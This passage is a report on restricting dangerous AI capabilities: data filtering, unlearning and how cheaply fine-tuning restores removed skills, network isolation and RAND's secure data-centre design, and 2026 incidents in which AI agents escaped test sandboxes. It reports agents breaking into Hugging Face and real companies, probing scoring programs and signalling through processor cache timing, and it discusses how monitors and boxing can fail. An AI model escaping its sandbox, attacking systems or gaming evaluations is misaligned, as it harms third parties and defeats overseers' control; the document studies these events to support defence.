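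Rathi and Radford estimated the slowdown of 7,000 by training each filtered model once, measuring its loss on medical text, and using the results for unfiltered models to work out how little computation would have produced the same loss. They gave each model training text in proportion to its size, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was therefore about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with some 20 million. That is smaller than any model in their series, so the exact slowdown probably depends on extending the curve for unfiltered models past the measured points. The gap between 30 and several thousand is still large enough to show that token filtering removes much more.

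The slowdown describes training on filtered text, while an attacker would use medical text, so it also doesn't measure how hard it is to restore the subject. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that had gone through a standard form of unlearning, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, perhaps because they deliberately filtered too much, whereas Rathi and Radford set their threshold to balance the two kinds of error.

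The classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11 per cent of tokens. Adding further errors at random made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything. A large enough model will still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text.

A filtered model still has to respond to questions on the missing subject, and confident but wrong medical answers could hurt someone. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with replaced tokens learned this distinction better than the unfiltered model and refused twice as many health questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine token filtering with refusals, so that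 the model has little to reveal if someone gets past the refusals.

### Confining a subject to parameters that can be deleted

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text in advance, which is expensive and never complete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make training more tolerant of missed documents. They reserved a small share of the parameters in each layer of the model for the unwanted subject. For documents labelled as being on that subject, the training software adjusted only the reserved parameters. For documents clearly on other subjects, it switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. It processed all other documents normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

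The method's advantage over filtering is that it also limits what the model learns from documents that nobody labelled. Once the reserved parameters have begun to handle the subject, unlabelled text about it mostly changes those parameters, even when the software doesn't restrict the adjustment. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they erased the reserved parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. If the same ratio held in the trillion-token example above, the 100 million missed tokens would teach the model about as much as an ordinary model would learn from 670,000. This estimate is speculative because the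 Spanish model had only 64 million parameters, although leakage fell as the models grew.

Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They compared their method, localisation, with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, localisation left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but the developer needs about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance. They acknowledge that tests of dangerous skills aren't meaningful for models this small, so they measured only how well the models predicted text.

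*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The researchers gave a model with 800 million parameters a separate small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp (an uncommon programming language). Text on virology always trained the virology module and only sometimes the shared core. The developer can then switch modules on or off for different customers, and training five versions takes about as much compute as training one. Switching off a module worked about as well as training a separate model on filtered data. The gap between models with and without the subject widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

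Each module had only about 40 million tokens on its subject to learn from, less than half of the 100 million that a 99 per cent filter would miss in the trillion-token example. A filter that catches nearly everything may therefore still leave enough to learn from, though the comparison is rough because Roland and colleagues trained their models on the specialist text several times.

### Unlearning after training

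Unlearning starts from a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining. A common method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), adjusts the weights until a set of texts about the unwanted subject produces internal activity that points in a random direction, while a set about other things produces nearly the same activity as before. The later layers then get little usable information from a question about the subject.

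RMU's effect is strong at first but easy to reverse. Shilov and colleagues applied it to a model trained on unfiltered Wikipedia, then fine-tuned the model on a mixture that was half biology. The model regained its original level of biology knowledge in 50 steps, while the model with localised knowledge and the strictly filtered one each took 350. Rathi and Radford found that RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. O'Brien and colleagues think that methods applied after training rarely change a model's knowledge deeply, which would explain why a little further training restores it.

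### What it costs to restore a subject

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) measures what it takes to reverse the filtering of training data. Protein language models predict the building blocks of a protein roughly as a language model predicts words, and developers usually release their weights. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, which was to predict how mutations affect a protein, the filtered models improved with size as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only about a third as much on viral proteins. Most of the damage was to a single family, the retroviruses.

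The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even for the largest model, complete recovery took at most 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, or about $80 of computing time. Using a similar calculation, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 today.

| Experiment | What the researchers removed, and how | Fine-tuning needed to restore it |
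|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | Biology, by RMU unlearning | 13 million tokens |
| | Biology, by filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| | Biology, by strict filtering or localisation | 92 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Weapons-related biology, by document filtering | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins, by filtering | 12 to 20 processor-hours |

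Filtering makes it several times more work to restore a skill, but the work is still trivial for anyone who has the weights and the right data. Increasing model size may not change this much. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of the original training needed to recover a skill rose with size in protein models, while Rathi and Radford found that it fell in language models.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle to fine-tuning a missing skill into a model. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and assembling a collection of truly dangerous instructions would take rare expertise. Computing costs also matter less when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because outsiders then need its permission to fine-tune the model.

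### Why programming is a harder case

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, in contrast to tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering toxic text has sometimes made models easier to provoke into producing it, perhaps because a model trained without such text can't recognise it well enough to avoid it. Programming is as precise as biology, but it doesn't come from a small share of the documents. At the 17 per cent that Meta reported for Llama 3, a trillion-token collection would contain 170 billion tokens of code. A filter that removed 99 per cent of it would leave 1.7 billion, more than five times the number of tokens O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning attack.

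Code is much easier to recognise than dangerous biology. A developer could leave out entire code archives without running a classifier on each file. The remaining code would be commands and short examples in manuals, textbooks and forum answers, which token filtering could in principle remove from the surrounding prose. These would be worth removing because a model might learn from them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

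It is less clear how much to remove, because spreadsheet formulas, configuration files, the structured requests that agents use to call tools and some mathematics all look like code. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) gives some evidence that code also overlaps with other skills inside the model. The study tried pruning, which deletes selected units of a trained model. Deleting the units most involved in mathematics removed that skill and left programming intact, but deleting those most involved in code, even 0.01 per cent of all units, made the model produce nonsense, probably because other skills used the same units. The model had already learned both subjects together, and one trained without code might organise its mathematics differently.

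RL could also rebuild a programming skill that filtering had mostly removed, a possibility the filtering experiments did not test. If a filtered model could still write one working program in a thousand attempts, ten thousand attempts would yield about ten programs to learn from. There would be nothing to reinforce only if its success rate were exactly zero. Keeping programming tasks out of RL might not be enough, because a model can also practise programming on any other task that is easier to solve by writing a program.

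The argument about scarce data also fails for programming, because someone who wants to teach a stolen model to program can download as much code as they like, along with tests that check the results. But programming may be easier to withhold than a fact in one respect, because it is probably harder to supply in the prompt. An abstract gives the answer to a biology question and a manual gives the rules of a programming language, but writing a long program that works also takes practice.

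### Experiments on programming itself

The most direct evidence comes from Aryabumi and colleagues, who trained a small model without code and found that it could not write programs. They did not try to restore the skill. Roland and colleagues did test whether fine-tuning restores what they had removed, but their core model kept all the common programming languages, and Lisp was the only one that could be removed. They also fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens per subject, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used.

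Unlearning experiments have targeted programming more directly. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes its own examples of what it should forget. The researchers gave it short Python exercises, collected about a thousand different solutions, and trained it to unlearn them. Its success rate on a demanding set of Python tests fell to zero, but it could still solve school mathematics problems. This is a better result than pruning achieved, and it suggests the two skills are separable to some extent. However, a model can fail every test because it no longer writes code in a usable form. Biology also came back quickly after RMU, which is a reason to doubt that the underlying programming skill had gone.

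Other researchers want a model to forget particular code, for example because it is under copyright, and still be able to program. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports that existing methods damaged general programming ability so badly that the model became unusable. The paper's explanation is that code has strict syntax and depends on exact relations between its parts, so small disturbances break it. *UNBIND* (2026) found the same problem in several earlier methods. Its own method leaves the weights unchanged. When a detector recognises the unwanted code, the method redirects the model's internal activity. This may suit a copyright dispute, but anyone with the weights can run the model without this method, just as they could run it without a classifier.

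These results show that it is easy to make a model worse at programming but hard to do so without harming its other abilities. Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would matter most for Tegmark's first prohibition. It would train a large model on data with all code filtered out, train it further with RL on other tasks, and then measure how much more training it needs to become a competent programmer.

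### Reducing hacking skill in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has tried the narrower approach of holding back a model's hacking ability while its programming improves. It introduced Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Bathgate reports for ITPro, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, that the company said it had tried to lower the new model's cyber capabilities relative to its other capabilities. According to The Decoder, Anthropic did this during training and also built safeguards to detect and block high-risk requests. The model got better at programming over the same period.

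In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, the blogger thezvi wrote that Opus 4.7 was similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber skill and far below Mythos Preview, though otherwise ahead of Opus 4.6. One would expect this result if Anthropic's attempt to reduce hacking had worked, but one might also see it if Opus 4.7 was too weak to make the jump that Mythos Preview had made. To tell the two apart, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without that attempt.

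The next model, Claude Opus 4.8, regained some of the skill. Its system card reported that without safeguards it was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests, though still substantially behind Mythos Preview. With safeguards on, it performed about as well as Opus 4.7. The additional skill was therefore in the weights, but the safeguards kept users from using much of it.

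## How a model can be isolated from networks, and what isolation costs

A developer that leaves a dangerous skill in a model's weights can still limit which systems the model can reach with it. People use "offline", "isolated" and "sandboxed" loosely, for arrangements that work and fail in different ways.

### Air gaps, one-way links, short lists and sandboxes

An air gap physically separates a computer system from all outside networks, so a person has to carry data in or out. According to *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet?*, a French article that relays reporting by The Verge, a properly built air gap makes remote hacking impossible. But even an isolated computer needs repairs, new data and new software, and people have to bring these in. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that attackers sometimes get into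 supposedly air-gapped systems, through ingenuity or with a bit of help. The operator therefore has to trust everyone who enters the building and everything they bring.

A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. In a common type, one end of an optical fibre has only a light source and the other has only a detector, so no software fault can reverse the flow. A power station that only needs to report its readings can use an outward link, so nobody outside can send it a command. An archive of secret documents needs an inward link, so that new documents can arrive but none can leave. According to Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, the US nuclear regulator requires either a diode or an air gap between a plant's reactor safety systems and outside communications.

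Ordinary network software doesn't work over a diode, because the receiver can't report missing messages, so the sender has to send each message more than once. If one transmission in a thousand is lost at random and the sender transmits each message three times, about one message in a billion never arrives. A bigger difficulty for AI is that a model has to receive questions and return answers, which requires at least two diodes pointing in opposite directions. Together they restore a two-way connection, and its safety depends on the equipment that checks the traffic on each path.

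A looser arrangement uses a firewall that blocks all traffic except to a short list of permitted services, for example a store of software packages and a server that collects logs. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes a "deny-by-default" policy at OpenAI, under which nothing can reach an outside network without explicit approval. The operator has to trust the firewall, every permitted service, and whatever those services can connect to. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got out in July 2026 through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a service of this type that keeps copies of software packages.

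A sandbox limits a program by software alone, often on a computer that other programs share and that has a working network connection. The operator has to trust the sandbox, the operating system beneath it and the processor. Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, made this point about the July break-in in a conference talk covered by Computertrends. The test machines were on a shared cloud computer with a setting that said "internet off", which he argues was a rule the models could get around, not an air gap. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that when OpenAI set agents to attack its own sandboxes, some communicated through the processor itself, by changing what was in its cache (its small, fast memory) and timing how long data took to load.

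| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Whatever people carry in | Whatever people carry out | Staff, visitors and deliveries |
| Inward one-way link | A stream of data | Nothing over the link | The diode, the people on site and the incoming data |
| Outward one-way link | Nothing over the link | A stream of data | The diode, the people on site and whoever receives the data |
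| Short list of permitted services | Replies from those services | Requests to those services | The firewall, each listed service and its own connections |
| Sandbox on a shared computer | Whatever the software admits | Whatever the software lets out | The sandbox, the operating system and the processor |

According to *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026), a report in Russian, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast that sandboxes work only up to a certain level of model capability. He added that monitoring can help, but that safety will in the end depend on how reliably a system's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Such a capability limit is plausible for sandboxes and lists of permitted services, because both depend on software, and a model that gets better at finding software flaws gets better at defeating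 them. It applies less to physical disconnection, because even a more capable model can't send data over a connection that doesn't exist. It would have to work through the people who carry things in and out.

### Guarding the weights and confining the model

Developers isolate computers to prevent theft of a model's weights and to keep the model from acting on the outside world, two purposes that are easy to confuse. In a typical agent, the weights stay on the developer's guarded servers, while the browser or program interpreter runs in a sandbox elsewhere. A developer can therefore protect the weights without restricting the agent's internet access, or the reverse.

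Stealing a model's weights also means moving far more data than sending a harmful command. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, a thief using the entire allowance would need about 23 days to copy the weights, which gives the security staff time to notice. A command to delete a customer's database takes fewer than a hundred bytes. Limiting outgoing traffic therefore makes theft much harder but does almost nothing to confine the model.

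Confidential computing likewise protects the weights without confining the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes how it could be used for inference, or running a trained model to get answers. Special hardware isolates the part of the processor and memory that handles the weights and the user's data, so other software on the machine can't read them. The hardware also produces a cryptographic proof of which program is running, which the owner of the weights can check before handing over the decryption key. But the answers still leave the machine as usual, so an agent that turns them into actions can do as much as before.

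An air gap serves both purposes, and so does blocking outgoing connections to all but a few services. Recording the traffic can also help with both. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tapping every wire between a data centre and the outside world and computing a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short code calculated from the data. Nobody can recover the data from the code, but changing even one character of the data almost certainly changes the code. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash, check that it matches, and have a separate facility inspect it without making it public.

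Hashes miss signals that are not in the data, such as small variations in when messages are sent, so the proposal adds a gateway device that removes these variations and anything hidden in message headers. It is aimed at data-centre operators who might do undeclared work and smuggle out the results. The same records could help investigators reconstruct a theft or an agent's break-in after the fact, but only if the traffic went through a tapped wire.

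The two purposes overlap if a model tries to copy itself. Sourbut distinguishes breaking out of a test environment, which AI agents have already done, from full escape, which is still hypothetical. To keep running after its developer shut it down, a model would need a copy of its weights elsewhere, so anything that slows a human thief would also slow the model.

Some organisations want an air gap for a different reason, to protect their own data. In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped AI systems on grounds of data sovereignty, security and privacy, and mention uses as sensitive as military strategy. A customer with an air gap can't send its questions to the developer's servers, so the developer has to install the model's weights in the customer's building. This keeps the customer's data on site, but it also adds another place from which the weights could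 be stolen.

### RAND's design for a highly secure data centre

A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither existing data centres nor the AI laboratories could stop a nation-state from stealing model weights. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that the company can't simply keep weights offline, because nearly all their benefit comes from using them online, both for customers and for the researchers who train new models.

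In August 2026, RAND, an American research institute with a long history of defence work, published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design intended to protect a model's weights while keeping them usable. It calls for purpose-built facilities at Security Level 5, which RAND defines as protecting trained models against the most advanced nation-state adversaries. The design aims to prevent both theft and tampering, and it covers the weights, the algorithms and the data that passes through during inference.

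The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts, so that an attacker who takes over one part doesn't automatically control the rest. Data diodes connect the parts, and engineers formally verify the rules for passing data between them, proving mathematically that the rules do what their specification requires. This gives more assurance than testing, because a proof covers every possible message. If a gate between two parts accepts 64-bit messages, there are about 18 billion billion possible messages, and testing a billion of them every second would take 585 years.

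A proof shows only that a design matches its specification. If the specification leaves out the timing of messages, an attacker may still be able to signal through timing. Proofs also become much harder as a system grows, which helps explain why RAND wants each component to have as few features as possible, down to the circuits.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. Fixed software gets no routine updates, so attackers can't slip in a malicious one, but it would be awkward for a company that releases a new model every few months. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Such users are few, the operator can identify them in advance, and they can tolerate inconvenience that consumers would not.

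RAND says builders could start today with proven technologies, and recommends beginning with detailed design and prototypes. It is therefore claiming that the necessary parts exist, but nobody has yet shown that they work together at full scale. The design is for inference, when the model is finished and its software can stay the same. During training, the weights and much of the software around them change constantly.

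RAND is mainly concerned with adversaries who attack the model from outside. One-way links and strict partitions would also restrict a model that tried to escape, but they would not stop it from giving bad advice in an answer the operator allowed through.

### A system that only answers questions

Long before chatbots, people who worried about advanced AI asked whether isolation could make it safe to use. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a paper on "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. An oracle has no tools, so nothing happens in the world unless a person reads its answer and chooses to act.

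The operator can narrow the connection further by restricting the form of the answers. A system that may reply only "yes" or "no" sends one bit of information per answer, though twenty answers are enough to pick out one of 1,048,576 possibilities. Counting bits measures how much the system can communicate, but not how much harm a wrong answer would do. Even a single bit can matter a great deal if the question is whether a drug is safe.

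The usual reply is that isolation fails as soon as anyone uses the system. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote, concedes that an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe, but points out that it would be useless. Suppose instead that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, who wants it to invent a new technology. To build it, she will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, because if people understood them they would not have needed the AI. The AI then acts on the world through her, without a network connection. The essay adds that a sufficiently capable AI could probably also persuade its human gatekeepers to release it, but its argument doesn't depend on this.

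The argument depends on Alice being unable to check the AI's answers. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If the AI tells her that 8,051 is 83 times 97, she can multiply the two numbers. A small program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, even if no person could have thought of the proof. For answers like these, the claim that using the system destroys its safety is too strong. A new drug is harder to check, because some effects take decades to appear. A large piece of software might be harder still if the system that wrote it is much better at programming than its reviewers.

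An oracle that gave only checkable answers could therefore be fairly safe and still useful to mathematicians, but such answers are a small part of what developers want to sell. The argument is also about systems far more capable than people. Experts can still check much of what today's models produce if they have enough time, and the lack of time is a more immediate problem. According to the essay, companies are connecting AI to email, photographs and calendars, which creates far too many interactions for people to monitor.

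The writers also think developers will not even try to confine their systems, because connected ones make more money. They mention a study that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks built around language models, 19 of which let an attacker run code remotely. They argue that if one careful company did confine its AI, a more reckless developer's AI would end up in control of the future.

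### Why developers have not air-gapped training

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would practically mean putting the research teams inside them, in Iowa or anywhere else in the world, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. Researchers now start experiments, inspect the results and fix failures from their offices or homes, but with a true air gap, they would have to be in the building to fix a failed run. Altman has put the cost of building and operating a gigawatt of computing for five years at $70 billion, or about $38 million a day, so waiting for someone to reach a site of that size would be expensive.

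An OpenAI security engineer, who posts anonymously but whose position the company has confirmed, said in September 2026 that training needs access to many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which models practise. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), the engineer said that almost every post drew five to ten comments asking why the company didn't simply disconnect its models. A fixed design like RAND's would suit such training badly, because each new tool or data source would need approval and someone to bring it in.

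Strict security is also hard on the people who work under it. Maginative reports that OpenAI keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, and that some staff found an early version of its secrecy rules almost impossible to work with. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." The company later refined the rules. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, studied how to protect research ideas rather than weights. It found that protecting them against highly capable states could require isolated sites, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation. A company that imposed them all could lose researchers to less restrictive competitors.

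According to InfoCom, Adler also doubted that the added security would justify the burden on a company acting alone. This doubt is more convincing when the aim is to confine agents than when it is to prevent the theft of weights. If one company confines its agents and its competitors don't, that company bears the whole burden while everyone else is still exposed to the competitors' agents. A company that guards its own weights gets much of the benefit itself, whatever the others do. Anthropic had begun to restrict its newer models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI moved its frontier training offline in October 2026, so OpenAI was not acting alone.

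OpenAI also avoided moving its staff. Clubic reports that its researchers still direct experiments remotely, but the models can access only a stored copy of the web. This is much cheaper than an air gap, but it leaves physical connections in place and relies on software to keep the models from using them. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, the company says complete isolation isn't feasible yet because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Some of the remaining connections are therefore there to make the models safer, but a model could also use any of them to reach outside networks.

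Researchers also worry that isolation makes tests less realistic. A sealed environment can't show how an agent would behave with real login systems, live commercial servers or other companies' agents. According to the French article on air gaps, The Verge's reporting treats this as a trade-off rather than a fundamental technical obstacle. OpenAI says that the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", which suggests that the loss is tolerable. The remaining evaluations may matter most for agents, because a stored website can't respond in every way that a real one would.

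### Agents that have to be online

A model isolated during training may still need network access once customers start to use it. Engadget notes that many of OpenAI's recent models are meant to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps on a person's behalf. Such agents can't do these tasks behind an air gap.

An agent asked to book a train ticket has to see which seats are free, reserve one before another customer takes it, pay, and confirm that the payment went through. A stored copy of the railway's website would show seats that have since sold and could not take payment. With an inward one-way link, the agent could see current prices but not order anything. With an outward one-way link, it could send an order but not find out whether the railway had accepted it. Booking requires a live connection in both directions, as does buying almost anything else.

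The customer or developer can still narrow that connection by allowing the agent to contact only the railway and the bank, limiting how much it may spend, and requiring the customer's approval before it pays. But a list of permitted sites doesn't control what the agent sends through them, so an agent allowed to use an email service can write to anyone. Customer approval works well for one ticket but poorly for hundreds of small decisions a day, because few people will read them all.

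Many other uses need no connection to the internet. A model can translate documents, summarise patient records or review a company's software on an isolated network, if the developer is willing to install it there. The model's information would slowly go out of date, which matters little for translation but a lot for medical advice.

Since many agents have to be online, another option is to disconnect the systems they could damage. In the talk that Computertrends covers, Vaughan proposed disconnecting from the public internet only those systems whose takeover could endanger many lives, including power grid and waterworks controls, air traffic control, emergency dispatch and weapons command. These systems would keep running on private lines, with data diodes wherever data had to leave. He would also ban AI from the isolated networks, since an air gap doesn't protect against AI that the operator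 has installed inside it.

Vaughan answered the objection that private lines would cost too much by saying that energy companies already own so much unused optical fibre along their routes that they rent it out. His proposal would also help against ordinary criminals. In July 2026 attackers hit more than thirty small water systems in Minnesota, and he said they didn't need AI because the controllers were on mobile modems with default passwords. But his list would not have included Hugging Face, a public website where people share AI models, because it has to be online for them to do that.

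## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the move to offline training

OpenAI cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training only after its agents broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic found similar break-ins in its records and also restricted internet access, though less widely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models ran without their usual safety guardrails because the company meant them to stay inside a sandbox. They got onto the internet through a flaw in the software and broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

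By OpenAI's later account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed it first and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The sandbox was also meant to keep the agents apart, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This resembles reward hacking, a familiar problem in reinforcement learning in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. If METR is right, a model with no wish to be free can still break out of a sandbox because something outside would help it score well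 on its task.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that the company also paused its staff's everyday use of a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI's explanation was that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such action is about 10 per cent over 100 steps and more than 99 per cent over 5,000. A model that looks safe in short tests can therefore be unsafe when it works for days.

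### Break-ins at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute

The news from OpenAI prompted other developers to review their own records. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its tests, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day when it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models got into the computer systems of real organisations. On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

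*Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and that six of them were involved in the incidents. In each case the model was playing a capture-the-flag exercise, a security contest in which the player breaks into a computer to find a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models treated the real systems they encountered as part of the exercise.

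Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even that low rate is a concern, because these runs reached real companies and developers run hundreds of thousands of tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a wider search that had found a fourth incident by September, also in a test built by the same partner. One model had attacked a company's website in four runs, and another had published a malicious software package.

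Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring that surround its released models but left the models' safety training in place. That training did not prevent the attacks, and it may always have been unlikely to, because a model that has learned not to attack real companies can still attack one it mistakes for a simulation.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute also reported an incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this time the cause was not a misconfiguration. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute responded by building network controls to restrict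 when agents can get online, and monitoring meant to block harmful actions as they happen.

### The August pause

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The company thus briefly imposed mild versions of two of Tegmark's prohibitions on its own research. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

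On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. RL was the obvious stage to pause because that is when models work with tools. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned RL run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

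OpenAI used the time to redesign its research network so that taking over one job, or a service supporting it, should not give an attacker or a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. The company removed shared services that might have flaws and cut back standing permissions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the company was investing in automated tests in which models continuously probe these boundaries with simulated attacks.

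OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. Small detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and should stop the activity if they can't.

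Under these rules, an agent could keep working for up to an hour after the monitors first flagged it. That may be quick enough to interrupt a long data theft, though an agent can send thousands of commands in an hour. Monitoring with this delay limits the damage and helps investigators afterwards, but it can't replace a barrier that stops the first command from leaving.

Anthropic also paused some of its training, saying in its 31 August statement that it had halted its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company reassigned teams, and that each had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Axios also notes that neither company was stopping altogether and that both used the milder word "pacing".

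### The September escape and the second pause

On 20 September one of OpenAI's models escaped again. It was being trained in an environment that should have had no internet connection, and it used a mistake in the network's configuration to reach a chatbot run by another company. According to Business Standard, OpenAI called this its first security incident of the kind since the one involving Hugging Face.

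OpenAI's offline environment already existed at the time of this escape on 20 September, and it had failed once by the time the company announced the policy a month later. In between, OpenAI strengthened the barriers around it. Some press accounts give the impression that OpenAI introduced offline training after the escape. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), for example, says that the new method began on 1 October, but it also reproduces OpenAI's statement that the model found a way outside its "offline world".

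OpenAI paused frontier training for the rest of September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an organised, evidence-backed argument about the risks of going ahead. Operators in aviation and nuclear power already write such cases. OpenAI conceded it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

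During the pause, OpenAI also set teams of agents, running on its strongest hacking models, to attack its own research environment. The tests found weaknesses in the environment's isolation, and OpenAI says it used the findings to strengthen its defences. TechCentral.ie reports that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than five centuries to read 100 billion tokens, so OpenAI has to rely on software to review nearly all of what its agents do.

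The agents did not find a route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, and OpenAI resumed frontier RL on 1 October. The result is good evidence about models as strong as the attackers but weaker evidence about their successors, and OpenAI acknowledges that future models may find flaws that the present ones missed. The company now also considers the results of large-scale attacks of this kind when deciding whether training may proceed.

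### What failed in each case

The incidents are often told together as a story about AI escaping, but the models came to be online for different reasons.

| Incident | Isolation that the operator intended | How the model came to be online |
|---|---|---|
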